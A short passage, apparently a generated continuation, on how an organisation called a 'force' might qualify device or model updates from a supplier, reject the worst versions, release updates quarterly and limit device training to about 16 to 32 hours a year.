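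General caution makes sense as part of the first qualification, because it could help even with an undiscovered mistake that both versions make. A force that also rejected the worst models and released the rest every three months could keep device training to roughly 16 to 32 hours a year. It would still need someone with the authority to tell a supplier that an update required more than a notice.
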